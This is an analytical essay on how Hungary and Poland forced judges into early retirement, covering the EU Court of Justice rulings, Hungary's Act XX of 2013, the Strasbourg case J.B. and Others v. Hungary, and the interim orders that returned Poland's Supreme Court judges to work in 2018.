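The Court weighed the hardship to the people affected against the benefit to society. Judges had a well-founded expectation of serving until 70, and Hungary abruptly lowered the retirement age to 62 with no transitional measures to protect that expectation. Their pensions would be at least 30% lower than their pay, so a judge who lost all eight years of service would lose at least 2.4 years' salary at constant pay, and more if she did not qualify for a full pension.

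The Court of Justice did not accept the earlier notice in the law of June 2011 as sufficient, because Hungary had not explained how judges could have known with enough certainty what would happen to them and prepared for it. Hungary also produced no evidence that a gentler reform would have failed. Hungary had to show why the harsh law was needed, so the Commission did not have to design a better one.

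Hungary's own pension reform made this particularly difficult. The general pension age was due to rise from 62 to 65, and parliament had spread the increase over eight years, starting in 2014. The pension law had been in force since January 2010, so the first people affected had four years' warning. Judges faced a change more than twice as large, and the first of them had six months' warning. Hungary did not explain the difference. The Court of Justice agreed with Kokott that this difference suggested the state had not taken the judges' interests into account in the same way as those of other public employees.

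This comparison is probably the most damaging part of the judgment for Hungary, because the government itself had justified the law as equal treatment with the rest of the public sector. If it had applied that standard to the pace of the change as well as to the retirement age, it would have phased the reduction in over many years.

### Why the law would not have balanced the ages

The Court of Justice held that the law was not an appropriate way to achieve Hungary's second aim, a balanced age structure, so it did not have to ask whether the law was necessary.

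The law would have opened many posts to young lawyers in 2012, when, by the Court's count, the state would replace eight age groups. In 2013 only one age group would reach the limit. After that, departures would slow further because the rising pension age would make each later group wait longer to leave.

Under the pension law's birth-year schedule, only five age groups of judges would have left in the eight years from 2014 to 2021, compared with eight in 2012 alone. Judges born in 1952 would have reached their retirement age between mid-2014 and mid-2015, those born in 1953 in 2016, and so on until those born in 1956 reached it by mid-2021. A lawyer who qualified in 2011 would have had excellent prospects of becoming a judge, while one who qualified in 2014 would have had rather poor ones. The lawyers appointed in 2012 would also have aged together, leaving the courts with one very large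 age group instead of a balanced mix.

Hungary argued that the two reforms only appeared inconsistent. It said that almost all member states were raising retirement ages, and that tying judges' retirement to the pension age would keep it in line with demographic and economic change. This is a sensible reason to link the two ages in the long run, but it does not explain why the state first had to replace eight age groups at once. The Court of Justice upheld the Commission's action.

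### The dispute over the legal ground

KTAR's *EU court nixes Hungary’s retirement age for judges*, a news report from the day of the judgment, notes that the Commission had questioned whether the change was part of an attempt to erode judicial independence. But the Commission's application to the Court of Justice relied only on the directive, so the Court ruled only on whether Hungary had discriminated by age.

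Halmai nevertheless criticises the Court of Justice for missing an opportunity to clarify what judicial independence means under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and when a change to judges' terms amounts to dismissal. He also regards its silence on these questions as a political decision. In his view, the government wanted to replace court presidents with loyal ones, and a judgment about discrimination against older workers did not address that aim.

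Kokott's opinion, called a View in this fast-moving case, suggests that the Court of Justice could have said more. According to Halmai, she wrote that the sudden retirement of so many judges raised doubts about the independence of the judiciary. The law did not target any individual judge or case, but she thought that states must avoid even indirect breaches of independence. The Court cited her View twice, on the uniform retirement age and on the contrast with the pension reform, but not on judicial independence.

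Because the case was decided under the directive on age discrimination, the Court of Justice considered whether aims of the kind Hungary put forward can be legitimate, without examining whether they were its real aims. Hungary lost the case, but the Court accepted both of its stated aims. The directive also treats a judge as an employee, so it protects her income and plans, as it does a notary's, but not the public's interest in an independent court.

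Other scholars defended the Court. Gyulavári and Hős (2013), whose article Halmai discusses, find its caution understandable because the organisation of the courts belongs to a country's constitutional order, which is arguably part of the national identity that the EU must respect under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. Dawson and Muir (2013), whom Halmai also cites, argue on more practical grounds that it was far easier for the Court to present itself as enforcing existing EU law than to judge a member state's constitution.

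Halmai replies that Article 2 of the same treaty commits every member state to democracy and the rule of law, and that these values should prevail if they conflict with national identity. This answers the argument from identity well, since a country can hardly claim dependent courts as part of its constitutional tradition, least of all Hungary, whose own Constitutional Court had just traced the irremovability of judges back to 1869. It is a weaker answer to Dawson and Muir, as Halmai himself concedes that relying on Article 2 in an infringement action would have been unusual. Scheppele did not propose a "systemic infringement action", in which the Commission would argue that several breaches together amounted to a breach of Article 2, until November 2013.

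In 2012 the directive was a much safer legal basis for the Commission's case. It had a settled test and a line of recent judgments on retirement ages, and the Commission did not have to prove a political motive. The Court of Justice later found that Article 19(1) of the treaty protects judges' tenure, and it applied that article to Poland in 2019. The article was already in force in 2012, but the Court had not yet interpreted it this way, so a case based on it could have failed or taken much longer. If the Commission had lost, the Hungarian government would have had an EU judgment in its favour.

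Even a claim under the directive was not certain to succeed, since Halmai notes that the Court of Justice had never before found an ordinary statutory retirement age in breach of EU law. After the ruling, states could still use retirement ages to manage the labour market, but they had to show that a change to the age limit gave people enough time to adapt. Belavusau's *On age discrimination and beating dead dogs* (2013) argues that the judgment was more instructive than Orbán suggested, because it made the law on age discrimination more precise and exposed shortcomings in the EU's own machinery.

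The critics are right that the judgment misdescribed the problem, but a ruling on independence might not have limited parliament more strictly. The Constitutional Court ruled on independence, and it also allowed parliament to lower the retirement age gradually. Under either ruling, a government could have lowered the age to 62 over a decade or so.

The legal ground mattered more for the remedy Hungary owed. If the wrong was that older employees lost pay and had no time to prepare, the state could plausibly remedy this with money and a slower timetable. But if the government had wrongly removed judges from their courts, the only remedy was to give them back the same posts, including the presidencies that others now held.

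## Hungary: why most judges did not get their posts back

After the Constitutional Court annulled the retirement law in July 2012, each judge still had to go to court to overturn her dismissal, as the Court of Justice noted in November. By the time most judges could return, other people held the leadership posts.

Neither official responsible for judicial appointments offered the judges a faster way to get their posts back. According to Halmai, Tünde Handó, the head of the National Judicial Office, was entitled to ask the President to reinstate them. She said instead that they should go to the labour courts, and that newly hired and promoted judges would keep their posts whatever the courts decided. President János Áder's office announced on 26 July that he had no power to withdraw his own decisions.

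### The labour courts

One of the first rulings came on 23 August, when the labour court in Zalaegerszeg found for a 62-year-old judge from Kaposvár, as XpatLoop's *Court Reinstates Judge Forced Into Retirement In Hungary* (2012) reports. The court pointed out that the Constitutional Court had struck down the retirement rule retroactively. Áder had signed her release on 6 July, according to Diplomacy & Trade's *Judge reinstated after forced into retirement* (2012), so she won within seven weeks, before she had stopped working. XpatLoop gives 1 October as the date her dismissal would have taken effect, but this was probably the day she would have gone off duty, since the July list ended judges' service on 31 December.

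The Hungarian Helsinki Committee reported that judges had filed about 150 lawsuits by September. The courts had decided three of them, all in the judges' favour, and the National Judicial Office had appealed against one. It was also unclear how a judge who won would get back into office, because the President, not a labour court, appoints judges.

According to Halmai, 164 judges sued and all won. The judgments required the courts that employed them to take them back if they asked, including into their leadership posts. At least one judge returned on 1 February 2013 under a final judgment. But each judge had to sue separately, and the government was meanwhile preparing a law that would change what they could win.

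### The government's first proposal

On 7 September 2012 the government submitted two bills that would have set the retirement age at 65. Judges who turned 65 before 2014 would have left at the end of 2013, and almost nobody over 62 could have held a leadership post. A 63-year-old court president who won her lawsuit could have returned as a judge but not as president. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee pointed out that the bills contained nothing for judges the state had already dismissed.

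In October the Venice Commission urged parliament to return the judges to their previous positions without making them reapply. The Court of Justice ruled in November. The Hungarian Government replied that the judgment concerned a law already repealed, and declined to comment further. But in December it submitted a new bill, which parliament passed on 11 March as Act XX of 2013. The Act took effect on 2 April, according to the European Court of Human Rights, although Halmai gives 25 March. That month Viviane Reding, the EU's justice commissioner, was still urging Hungary to reinstate the judges and prosecutors, as JURIST's *EU official* (2013) reports.

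### Act XX of 2013

The new Act lowered the retirement age by five years over ten years, instead of by eight years within one year. From 2023 all judges would retire at 65. Until then the limit depended on the year of birth: 70 for judges born before 1945, 68 and a half for those born in 1949 or 1950, 67 for those born in 1953, and 65 for those born in 1957. A judge born in December 1950 could therefore serve until June 2019. Judges born from 1944 to 1957 would leave gradually over nine years.

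The Act also addressed the Constitutional Court's objection about legal form. It defined the general retirement age as the highest age in the pension law, with a minimum of 65. Parliament could still raise the age for judges by amending the pension law with a simple majority, but could not lower it below 65 this way.

Judges old enough for a pension now had to choose between it and their salary. Halmai writes that they had sixty days to decide, and that a judge who did not suspend her pension faced dismissal in a fast-track disciplinary procedure. This rule, which Parliament could have adopted in 2011, addressed the government's complaint about judges who drew both and removed no one who accepted the condition.

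Judges who had already lost their posts had thirty days to choose one of three options, which the European Court of Human Rights sets out in *J.B. and Others*:

- They could return to judicial service at their old court, with back pay.
- They could take a stand-by post, which topped up their pension to 80% of their last basic salary. The head of the National Judicial Office could call them back to work for up to two years in every three.
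- They could take a lump sum of twelve months' pay, free of tax, and sue for any financial loss beyond it.

Judges who had turned 70, or would do so within six months, could not use the Act to return and received the lump sum.

Under the Act, presidents of judicial panels (small groups of judges who hear cases together) got their positions back even if someone else now held them. Court presidents, vice-presidents and heads of division, who serve fixed terms, could return to their posts only if the posts were still vacant. Otherwise they returned as ordinary judges and received the leadership allowance until their original terms would have ended.

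Judges who complained to the European Court of Human Rights claimed that only two such posts were still vacant in the whole country, according to the court's 2014 summary of their account. Halmai also writes that in most cases someone else already held the post. Ten of the judges affected were presidents of county or regional courts. If the complainants were right, at least eight of those ten could not return to their presidencies under the Act.

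This rule let the state benefit from its own delay, because the previous holder could not recover any leadership post that Handó's office had filled before April 2013. One defence of the rule is that the new court presidents had done nothing wrong and had their own claim to a secure term, but the same was true of the new panel presidents, and the Act still reinstated their predecessors.

The restriction also became a permanent part of the law on judges, so it applies to any court leader the state unlawfully dismisses in future. Amnesty International Hungary and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2021) criticised the legislation because it still did not guarantee that such judges would get their leadership posts back.

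### How many judges returned

The available counts cover different groups of people:

| Group | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who sued in the labour courts | 164 | Halmai |
| Of these, judges who asked to return and did so | 56 | Halmai |
| Strasbourg applicants who returned to service | 28 | European Court of Human Rights |
| Strasbourg applicants who took a stand-by post | 1 | European Court of Human Rights |
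| Strasbourg applicants who took the lump sum | 52 | European Court of Human Rights |

By Halmai's figures, 34% of the judges who sued went back to work. Excluding two prosecutors among the 52 people who took the lump sum, the Strasbourg figures cover 79 judges, of whom 28 (35%) returned. Many judges probably went to both courts, so the two counts should not be added together. Another 73 judges withdrew their Strasbourg complaints. The court reports that one of them had returned but does not report what happened to the rest.

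Hungary removed between 200 and 274 judges, so the 56 who returned make up between 20% and 28% of the total. The true share may be slightly higher, since judges who had never sued could also return under Act XX. Neither source separates the judges who regained their old post from those who returned to a lesser one. If only two leadership posts were vacant, nearly all the former court leaders who returned must have taken lesser posts.

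Most of the judges who won in court did not return, because they did not ask to. Those who took the lump sum told the Strasbourg court that they had decided against returning because many of them could not get their original positions back.

Age seems to have mattered as well. The Strasbourg court's list of applicants gives each judge's date of birth. Of the 24 dismissed judges born in 1949 or 1950, 15 returned, compared with 13 of the 55 born earlier. Older judges had less time left to serve, which made the lump sum more attractive. If a judge's pension was 30% below her pay, twelve months' pay equalled the difference between the two over three years and four months. In April 2013 a judge born in 1946 had at most a little over three years left, so she would be hardly worse off taking the lump sum than returning, apart from the back pay she gave up. Each month of delay therefore reduced the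 number of judges likely to return, even if nobody refused a request.

The Hungarian courts treated taking the lump sum as the judge's own decision. One former head of division said he had taken it only because someone else now held his post, and he sued for the earnings he lost after the first year. In September 2016 the Kúria upheld a judgment against him, in which the lower court found that he had caused the loss himself by not asking to return. Judges who did return could get more. In April 2014 the Kúria upheld an award of 1 million forints (about €3,300) to a reinstated judge for the harm to her dignity, in addition to compensation for her financial losses, although the court that employed her could not have prevented the dismissal.

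### The Commission closes the case

The European Commission (2013) closed its case against Hungary on 20 November 2013. It gave these reasons, which the Strasbourg court later quoted:

- Hungary was now lowering the retirement age to 65 over ten years, in line with the general retirement age.
- All the judges and prosecutors whom Hungary had forced to retire had a right to return to their posts without going to court.
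- They would receive the pay they had lost.

The second reason was true only if "their posts" meant the post of judge. It was wrong for most court leaders and for judges over 70. The Commission said it had closely monitored how Hungary applied the law, so it presumably knew this.

The Commission had sued over age discrimination, so it had little left to pursue once Hungary phased in the new retirement age and paid the judges for lost work.

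In a resolution of 3 July 2013, passed by 370 votes to 248 with 82 abstentions, the European Parliament called on Hungary to return dismissed judges to their previous positions, including court leaders whose posts were no longer vacant. The Commission closed the case four and a half months later without securing this.

Halmai accepts that the new law adequately settled the affected judges' employment and social position. But he does not consider the rulings a victory for the rule of law, because in his view the government had succeeded in replacing most court presidents with loyal ones. Even if the government had no such motive, an official elected by the governing majority chose the new leaders, and they stayed in office after two courts ruled against the law that created the vacancies.

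### J.B. and Others v. Hungary

The 158 judges and two prosecutors who complained to the European Court of Human Rights in 2012 waited six years for a decision. By then Péter Paczolay, whose opinion had decided the Constitutional Court case, was a judge at the Strasbourg court, and he withdrew from their case.

The applicants claimed that the law discriminated against them because of their age. They also claimed that it violated their right to property, because they had a legitimate expectation of keeping their status and salary until age 70. They further complained that Act XX had made their lawsuits in Hungary pointless. Some labour courts had ordered that judges be given back their old leadership posts, which the Act made virtually impossible. The Strasbourg court itself added the question of whether Hungary had violated the applicants' right to respect for private life.

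On 27 November 2018 the court ended the case without finding any violation. It removed the 73 applicants who had withdrawn and two judges who had stayed in their posts because the Constitutional Court annulled the law before it applied to them. It held that Hungary was not responsible for the retirement of the four judges who had asked to retire.

The court held that the 52 people who had taken the lump sum could no longer claim to be victims, because the payment was adequate. The smallest payment was about €25,000, five times what the court had awarded each judge in a 2017 case about unlawful dismissals in Ukraine. The court also stressed that the applicants had been free to choose between the options. But three of the judges who took the lump sum had already turned 70 when the Act came into force, so the Act gave them no right to return.

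That left 29 judges who had returned or taken a stand-by post. Their property claim failed because future income counts as a possession only once a person has earned it or it is definitely payable. Their discrimination claim failed as a result, because Article 14 of the Convention applies only in areas that another Convention right covers.

The court said that parliaments may intervene in pending lawsuits only for compelling reasons. It found such reasons here, because Hungary had to settle the position of the dismissed judges quickly and had acted on the rulings against it. The Act did not change final judgments and let each judge decide whether to return. This reasoning is convincing for ordinary judges, who got what they had sued for, but less so for a court leader whose lawsuit was still pending, since she could no longer win back a post that someone else now held.

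The Hungarian government had conceded that it had interfered with the judges' private life and argued only that it had good reasons for doing so. The court still held that the right to private life did not apply at all. In *Denisov v. Ukraine*, decided two months earlier, it had required proof that a dismissal had very serious effects on the person's private life. The 29 judges had described a sharp fall in income and damage to their reputations, but they gave no individual evidence and had since received their back pay. The court also thought that losing a leadership post was not serious enough, because their main professional role was being a judge.

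That describes a judge's private life fairly but leaves out the effect on the courts. The applicants had called their removal a serious attack on the independence of the whole judiciary, but the court was deciding whether Hungary had violated their individual rights and did not rule on that point. András Baka won his case in 2016 over the early end of his term as Supreme Court president, but even he received compensation and did not get his post back.

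### The rules for ordinary judges today

The phased reduction ended on 1 January 2023, and ordinary judges now normally retire at 65. In December 2024 parliament adopted the 14th Amendment to the Fundamental Law, which lets judges serve until 70 in cases defined by a cardinal act. Act XLIX of 2025, passed on 11 June, changed how judges can continue past 65.

Amnesty International Hungary and others (2026) criticise how parliament made both changes. A parliamentary committee proposed the constitutional change late on 12 December 2024, and parliament adopted it five days later. In April 2025 the Justice Ministry sent the National Judicial Council a 75-page draft of the second law just before offices closed on a Friday and gave it seven days to respond. The council complained to the Constitutional Court, which rejected the complaint because the council had managed to prepare comments.

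The 2011 law offered no judge an extension. Before parliament passed the detailed rules, Farkas (2025) warned in *Hungary’s 14th Constitutional Amendment* that any individual assessment would let the authorities hand-pick who stays. Judges approaching 65 would then feel pressure to meet real or perceived expectations. How serious this risk is depends on who decides and how strictly the criteria bind them.

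The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the constitutional and legislative amendments* (2025) covers the appointment and retirement of Hungarian judges. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly requested it through the president of its monitoring committee, and the Commission adopted it at its session of 13 and 14 June 2025. The Hungarian parliament had passed Act XLIX on 11 June. In January 2026 the general retirement age for judges was still 65, though the law allowed service until 70 in certain cases.

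## Poland: the interim order that returned judges to work

The Court of Justice ordered the Polish judges' return on 19 October 2018, 17 days after the Commission applied for interim measures. Unlike in Hungary, nobody had yet replaced the First President or the two chamber presidents whom the law had retired. The judges had spent the summer resisting the law, with mixed results.

### The First President's term

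On 28 June 2018, six days before the first retirements, the Supreme Court's judges met in general assembly. All 63 who attended voted to declare that Małgorzata Gersdorf remained First President until 30 April 2020, as TVN24's *Supreme Court resolution* (2018) reports. The judges reasoned that a statute cannot shorten a term set by the constitution. In January, the assembly of the Polish Supreme Court (2018) had already declared several provisions of the new laws unconstitutional.

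President Andrzej Duda held that the new retirement age took precedence over the constitutional term. In *Polish Chief Justice of the Supreme Court Under Pressure* (2018), Sadurski, a legal scholar and fierce critic of the government, recounts a television interview in which Duda was asked whether a later majority might shorten his own term in the same way. Duda replied that he was a long way from 65. Sadurski thought Duda had misunderstood the problem. Sadurski was right, because a majority that can cut a term short by setting a retirement age can also do so by setting some other condition for holding the office.

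On 3 July Gersdorf and Duda both chose Józef Iwulski, the president of the court's labour chamber, to run the court. Gersdorf named him to stand in during her absence, while Duda regarded him as acting head until a successor to Gersdorf could be appointed. The new law let the President appoint an acting First President, but Duda relied instead on a surviving provision of the old law, under which the First President picks a deputy for when she is away. Sadurski points out that this implied Gersdorf was still in office. He infers that Duda could not find a judge willing to accept an appointment under the new law. Iwulski said that his authority came from Gersdorf.

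Gersdorf went to work on 4 July in front of a cheering crowd. *Poles Protest the Forced Retirements of Judges Under New Law* (Gera and Scislowska, 2018) reports that Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki defended the changes in the European Parliament that day, saying judges were more independent than before. The government also argued that an untouchable "caste" of judges had controlled the courts, and that putting them under the elected branches made them answerable to voters. This is a serious argument about democracy, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's position before the EU court in Luxembourg, where it presented the law as an adjustment of retirement ages.

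Over the summer Gersdorf's refusal to leave was mostly symbolic. TVN24's *Supreme Court spokesperson on current situation in the court* quotes the spokesman, Michał Laskowski, as saying that she was about to go on holiday and, as far as he knew, had signed no official documents after 3 July. She was back in the building on 18 July, when Reuters' *Polish judge enters Supreme Court at heart of dispute* quoted her calling the situation "very tense and dramatic". An aide to President Duda later confirmed that Duda was looking for a new First President. Fox News' *Poland court vacancy disputed by chief justice holding seat* reports that Gersdorf responded on the radio that only her death could end her term early.

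### How the other judges responded

The European Commission's *Rule of Law in Poland / Article 7 (1) TEU Reasoned Proposal* (2018), a paper for a December meeting of EU governments, records that nine of the other 26 judges over 65 formally applied for a discretionary extension. Seven stated that they were fit and ready to keep serving, but would not ask permission through a procedure they considered unconstitutional and humiliating. The remaining ten, like Gersdorf, submitted nothing.

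Sadurski took those ten judges' silence to mean they had accepted retirement. The Supreme Court had warned against that reading in May, and the judges' actions in October support the court's view.

The authorities processed twelve applications, so they must have counted three of the seven statements as requests. They rejected the other four as late. On 12 July the National Council of the Judiciary gave favourable opinions on five of the twelve judges and unfavourable ones on the other seven. Four of the judges who received unfavourable opinions appealed and asked the council for its reasons.

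On 11 September Duda allowed five judges to stay for three years and refused the other seven. The numbers match the council's opinions exactly, which is consistent with him following its advice, as Poland had said he would. But he also announced that he did not have to give reasons, and that the pending appeals made no difference because he did not need the council's opinion to decide.

The seven judges Duda retired included the presidents of the criminal and labour chambers. The labour chamber's president was Iwulski, whom Duda had chosen ten weeks earlier to lead the court.

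| Response to the new age limit | Judges | Outcome by 12 September 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| No application or statement, including Gersdorf | 11 | Retired on 4 July |
| Statement treated as late | 4 | Retired on 4 July |
| Treated as an application, President agreed | 5 | Stayed for three more years |
| Treated as an application, President refused | 7 | Retired on 12 September |

The law had therefore retired 22 of the court's 72 judges, or 31%, although Gersdorf and her colleagues disputed that it could do so.

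### The Supreme Court suspends the law itself

A national court that is unsure what EU law requires can put questions to the Court of Justice and wait for the answer before deciding its own case. On 2 August 2018, seven Polish Supreme Court judges used this procedure in a dispute over whether someone had to pay into the social insurance system (Polish Supreme Court, *Postanowienie*, 2018). The dispute was not about judges' retirement, but two members of the panel had turned 65, and the panel had to know whether they were still judges before it could give a valid ruling.

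The panel referred five questions, according to konstytucyjny.pl, a Polish website on constitutional law. They concerned the EU's ban on age discrimination, which was the ground on which the Commission had sued Hungary, and judicial independence, the ground on which it would sue Poland. The Court of Justice registered the reference as case C-522/18.

The judges also suspended the retirement provisions until the Court of Justice replied. They relied on Poland's Code of Civil Procedure, read together with two treaty articles, one on references to the Court of Justice and one on member states' duty to cooperate loyally with the EU.

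The President's office replied the same day that the suspension had no proper legal basis and did not bind the President or any other authority. On 23 August the Prosecutor General, who was also the justice minister, asked the Constitutional Tribunal to declare the panel's reading of the Code unconstitutional. According to Emerging Europe's *Poland’s Supreme Court stands firm against government interference*, Laskowski insisted that the court had a full legal basis and was only referring a disputed rule to an independent body.

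The government's objection had some merit, because the judges were deciding on their colleagues' tenure, two of them had a personal interest, and the suspension affected far more than one person's insurance. But a reference without a suspension would have been useless to the judges concerned. The Court of Justice closed the case on 29 January 2020 without answering the questions, because a ruling was no longer needed, according to *CJEU Case C-522/18 / Order* (2020), an entry in the database of the EU's human rights agency, FRA.

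Each side followed its own view of the law. On 12 September Duda signed the seven refusals under a provision that the Supreme Court had suspended. On the same day, a Supreme Court panel that included two of the affected judges ruled that, because of the suspension, they could continue to sit. Anyone with a case before such a panel had reason to wonder whether the judgment would stand. The judges had slowed the law down, but they could not make the President comply or stop him from appointing new judges.

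### The new appointments

Duda had enlarged the Supreme Court from 93 posts to 120 on 29 March 2018, a few days before the law took effect. He advertised 44 vacancies on 29 June and 11 more on 28 August, including Gersdorf's post.

Parliament amended the law on 20 July to speed up appointments. The procedure for choosing a new First President could originally begin only once the court had 110 judges, and the amendment reduced this to 80. It also limited rejected candidates' power to delay an appointment by appealing.

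On 28 September the Supreme Administrative Court, Poland's highest court for disputes with public authorities, suspended the council's nominations to the civil chamber and to a new chamber for extraordinary appeals. Twelve days later Duda appointed 26 judges to those two chambers. He had appointed ten judges to a new disciplinary chamber in September, and he appointed one to the criminal chamber in October, for a total of 37.

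If the 22 judges stayed out, 50 of the original 72 would remain, and new appointees could fill the other 70 of the 120 posts (58%). If the 22 came back, new appointees could fill at most 48 posts (40%). Assuming no other judge left, the return of the 22 could therefore decide which group formed the majority.

### The order of 19 October 2018

The Commission asked the Court of Justice to order interim measures without waiting for Poland's reply, because it feared immediate and irreparable harm. The Court's Vice-President, Rosario Silva de Lapuerta, provisionally granted everything the Commission had requested. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Poland must immediately suspend the application of the provisions of national legislation* (2018) gives her reasoning on each of the three conditions for interim measures.

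She applied a low standard to the Commission's case at this stage. Its arguments did not seem manifestly inadmissible or wholly unfounded, so she found it conceivable that the case was plausible.

She found the case urgent because the retirements and appointments together were changing the Supreme Court's membership profoundly and immediately. Nobody can appeal against that court's judgments, so if the Commission eventually won, everyone whose case the court had decided in the meantime would be left with a final ruling from a court that lacked the guarantees of independence.

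The balance of interests clearly favored the order. It would only postpone Poland's law if Poland won, but without it, the damage to people's right to an independent court could be irreparable if the Commission won.

Poland had to do four things immediately:

- It had to suspend the provisions on the lower retirement age and on discretionary extensions, together with every measure taken under them. This included the retirements that had already happened.
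- It had to ensure that the affected judges could continue in the posts they held on 3 April 2018, with the same status, rights and conditions of employment.
- It could not appoint judges to replace them, appoint a new First President, or name anyone to lead the court in Gersdorf's place.
- It had to tell the Commission within a month what it had done to comply, and report again every month after that.

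The second duty covered leadership posts as well as membership of the court, so Gersdorf was entitled to return as First President and the two chamber presidents as heads of their chambers. The third duty kept those posts open, a protection the Hungarian judges had not had.

The ban on appointments applied only to replacements for the affected judges. On 8 November, Duda appointed two more judges to the criminal chamber, both proposed by the council before parliament changed how council members were chosen. The Supreme Court told the Commission that the new judges had not taken the affected judges' posts. This would have been hard to check, since Poland maintained that the court's posts did not belong to particular judges.

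The European Commission did not ask for a daily penalty payment, although the Court of Justice had claimed the power to impose one in the Białowieża forest case. In its December paper, the Commission gave a fairly mild warning that Poland's monthly reports would help it decide whether to request financial sanctions. It had little disobedience to complain about, unlike in the forest case, since the judges were back at work within three days.

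### All 22 judges report for work

On 22 October Gersdorf summoned the judges whom the law had retired. The Supreme Court told the Commission that all 22 had reported for duty, and it soon assigned cases to some of them. The 15 judges in the first group had been officially retired for 110 days, and the seven in the second group for 40. The President had allowed the other five judges over 65 to stay, so all 27 were now in service.

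These figures cover only the Supreme Court. The Batory Foundation's *The rule of law in Poland* (2019) notes that the rules also forced judges of the Supreme Administrative Court to retire at 65.

Several things made it easy for the judges to return. Unlike the Hungarian judges, they did not have to win lawsuits first, because the order had suspended the retirements. Their posts were still open, they had been away for a few months at most, and nobody had yet offered them money to stay away. The Supreme Court's leadership could call them in and give them cases without waiting for the government.

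In its first report to the Commission, on 19 November, the government said that the order had no direct effect in Poland and that parliament would have to pass a law to carry it out. It also doubted whether the Court of Justice had the power to issue such an order. In the government's view, the 22 judges were still retired and had no authority to decide cases.

Bogdanowicz and Taborowski (2020), in *How to Save a Supreme Court in a Rule of Law Crisis*, note that the order interfered with the national legislature's autonomy, because it in effect told Poland to bring back a law that parliament had repealed. This raised the question of whether the judges could return based on the order alone. Bogdanowicz and Taborowski conclude that the Court of Justice apparently thought they could, and point out that Gersdorf had recalled the judges solely on that basis.

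On 5 November the president of the criminal chamber, one of the 22 returned judges, decided not to assign cases to a newly appointed judge because other candidates were still appealing against the appointment. Four days later, the National Council of the Judiciary resolved that the chamber president was a "retired judge" who could not make judicial or administrative decisions. The Supreme Court regarded this as a threat of disciplinary action against any returned judge who carried out official duties. Some of the new judges publicly criticised the chamber president's decision, while the president of the civil chamber defended him.

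### The Grand Chamber's order of 17 December 2018

The Vice-President's order applied only until the Court of Justice had heard both sides on interim measures. The Grand Chamber held a hearing on 16 November, at which Hungary supported Poland, and confirmed all four measures on 17 December. *Ordonnance de la Cour (grande chambre)* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) deals with Poland's objections in detail.

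The Commission argued that lowering the retirement age for sitting judges breached their irremovability, and that the President's power to grant extensions exposed them to pressure. The Grand Chamber found both complaints plausible enough to meet the low threshold for interim measures, though one would have been enough.

Poland objected that the Court of Justice had never before ruled in an infringement action on how a state organises its supreme court. The Grand Chamber thought this novelty made the case more suitable for a full examination. Poland also said even a preliminary assessment would require a very precise analysis of both sides' arguments, which the judges took as further evidence of a genuine dispute. Such arguments do little to help a government at this stage, because stressing the difficulty of the case makes the other side's position more plausible.

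Poland also complained that the Commission was speculating about how the President might behave. The Grand Chamber replied that the Commission's complaint was that the law enabled him to put pressure on judges, not that he would do so. Poland compared its rules with those of France, the United Kingdom and the Court of Justice itself, but the Grand Chamber held that similar rules elsewhere could not show that the Commission had no case.

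**Serious and irreparable harm.** The Grand Chamber found the case urgent mainly because of the harm to the EU's legal order, whereas the Vice-President had stressed the harm to individuals. Courts in one EU country regularly enforce judgments from another, or hand over suspects to it, because they trust its courts to be independent. If they stopped trusting Polish courts, they might refuse to recognise Polish judgments. The harm was more serious because lower Polish courts follow the Supreme Court's interpretation of the law.

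Poland called this loss of trust hypothetical. The Grand Chamber answered with an example from earlier in 2018, when the Irish High Court, concerned about the Polish courts, asked the Court of Justice whether it could surrender a suspect to Poland. One case did not prove that trust had collapsed, but the Commission only had to show that serious harm was sufficiently probable.

Poland also argued that the matter could hardly be urgent because the Commission had waited more than six months after the law's adoption to start the infringement procedure. This was its best argument on urgency, since the Commission had known about the planned change throughout the legislative process. The Grand Chamber excused the delay because the Commission had spent that time in talks with Poland under the EU's separate rule-of-law procedure, and because Poland had amended the law as late as May. The decision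 was probably right, since otherwise the Commission would lose access to interim measures whenever it tried to persuade a government first.

Finally, Poland argued that no order was needed because the Court of Justice was already handling the main case under the accelerated procedure. The Grand Chamber rejected this too, since a faster ruling would not prevent harm that occurred before the judgment.

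**The balance of interests.** The Grand Chamber asked which situation would be easier to reverse after the final judgment. Poland made several practical objections:

- Suspending the new age limit would leave the Supreme Court with no retirement age at all. The Grand Chamber held that the previous rules would apply again for as long as the suspension lasted.
- An interim order could not undo retirements that had already happened, because it could not have retroactive effect. The Grand Chamber answered that reinstatement was an immediate effect of suspending the law and the retirement decisions.
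- Suspending the rules on extensions would achieve little, because only one more judge would reach 65 before April 2019 and the next would do so about two years later. If so, almost the whole effect of the law fell on judges already over 65, who were the ones the order was meant to return.
- Reinstated judges could not finish any cases, because the average case took seven months. The Grand Chamber held that organisational difficulties could not outweigh the interest in an independent court. The final judgment came eight months after the judges returned, so they had time to finish an average case anyway.
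- A judge who returned for an uncertain period might not be independent. Poland offered no evidence for this. The argument also resembled the Commission's own complaint about judges who depended on the President for another three years.

Poland's most important objection was that it did not need to stop appointing replacements, because posts at the Supreme Court were interchangeable. If the Commission won, the retired judges could take any vacant posts, and if there were none, the President could create more.

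The Grand Chamber thought that interchangeable posts made the problem worse. All vacancies went into a common pool, and the President was filling them quickly, so nobody could guarantee that a judge would get her old position back. He could create extra seats for ordinary judges, but this was at his discretion, so their return would again have depended on him. Extra seats also would not help Gersdorf or the two chamber presidents, because there can be only one First President and one head of each chamber.

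The Grand Chamber concluded that the order would at worst keep the old retirement rules in place for a limited period. Poland also claimed that its constitution did not allow the legislation needed to reinstate the judges, but a member state cannot rely on domestic law to avoid its obligations under EU law.

### The law of 21 November 2018

By then parliament had passed a law to reverse the retirements. Members of the governing party introduced it on 21 November, two days after the government's letter to the Commission. The lower chamber adopted it the same day, and the Senate on 23 November. The President had not yet signed it when the Commission prepared its paper for the meeting on 11 December. According to Bogdanowicz and Taborowski, it took effect on 1 January 2019.

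The law restored the retirement age of 70 for every judge appointed to the Supreme Court before it took effect, including those Duda had appointed that autumn. It also abolished the discretionary extensions and ended the pending appeals about them. The five judges who had the President's permission to stay no longer needed it, so they would not have to reapply after three years.

The law returned the 22 retired judges to their posts and treated their service as uninterrupted. This dealt with the government's objection that the order alone could not bring them back. It also made it harder to challenge decisions they had taken since 22 October on the ground that they were still retired.

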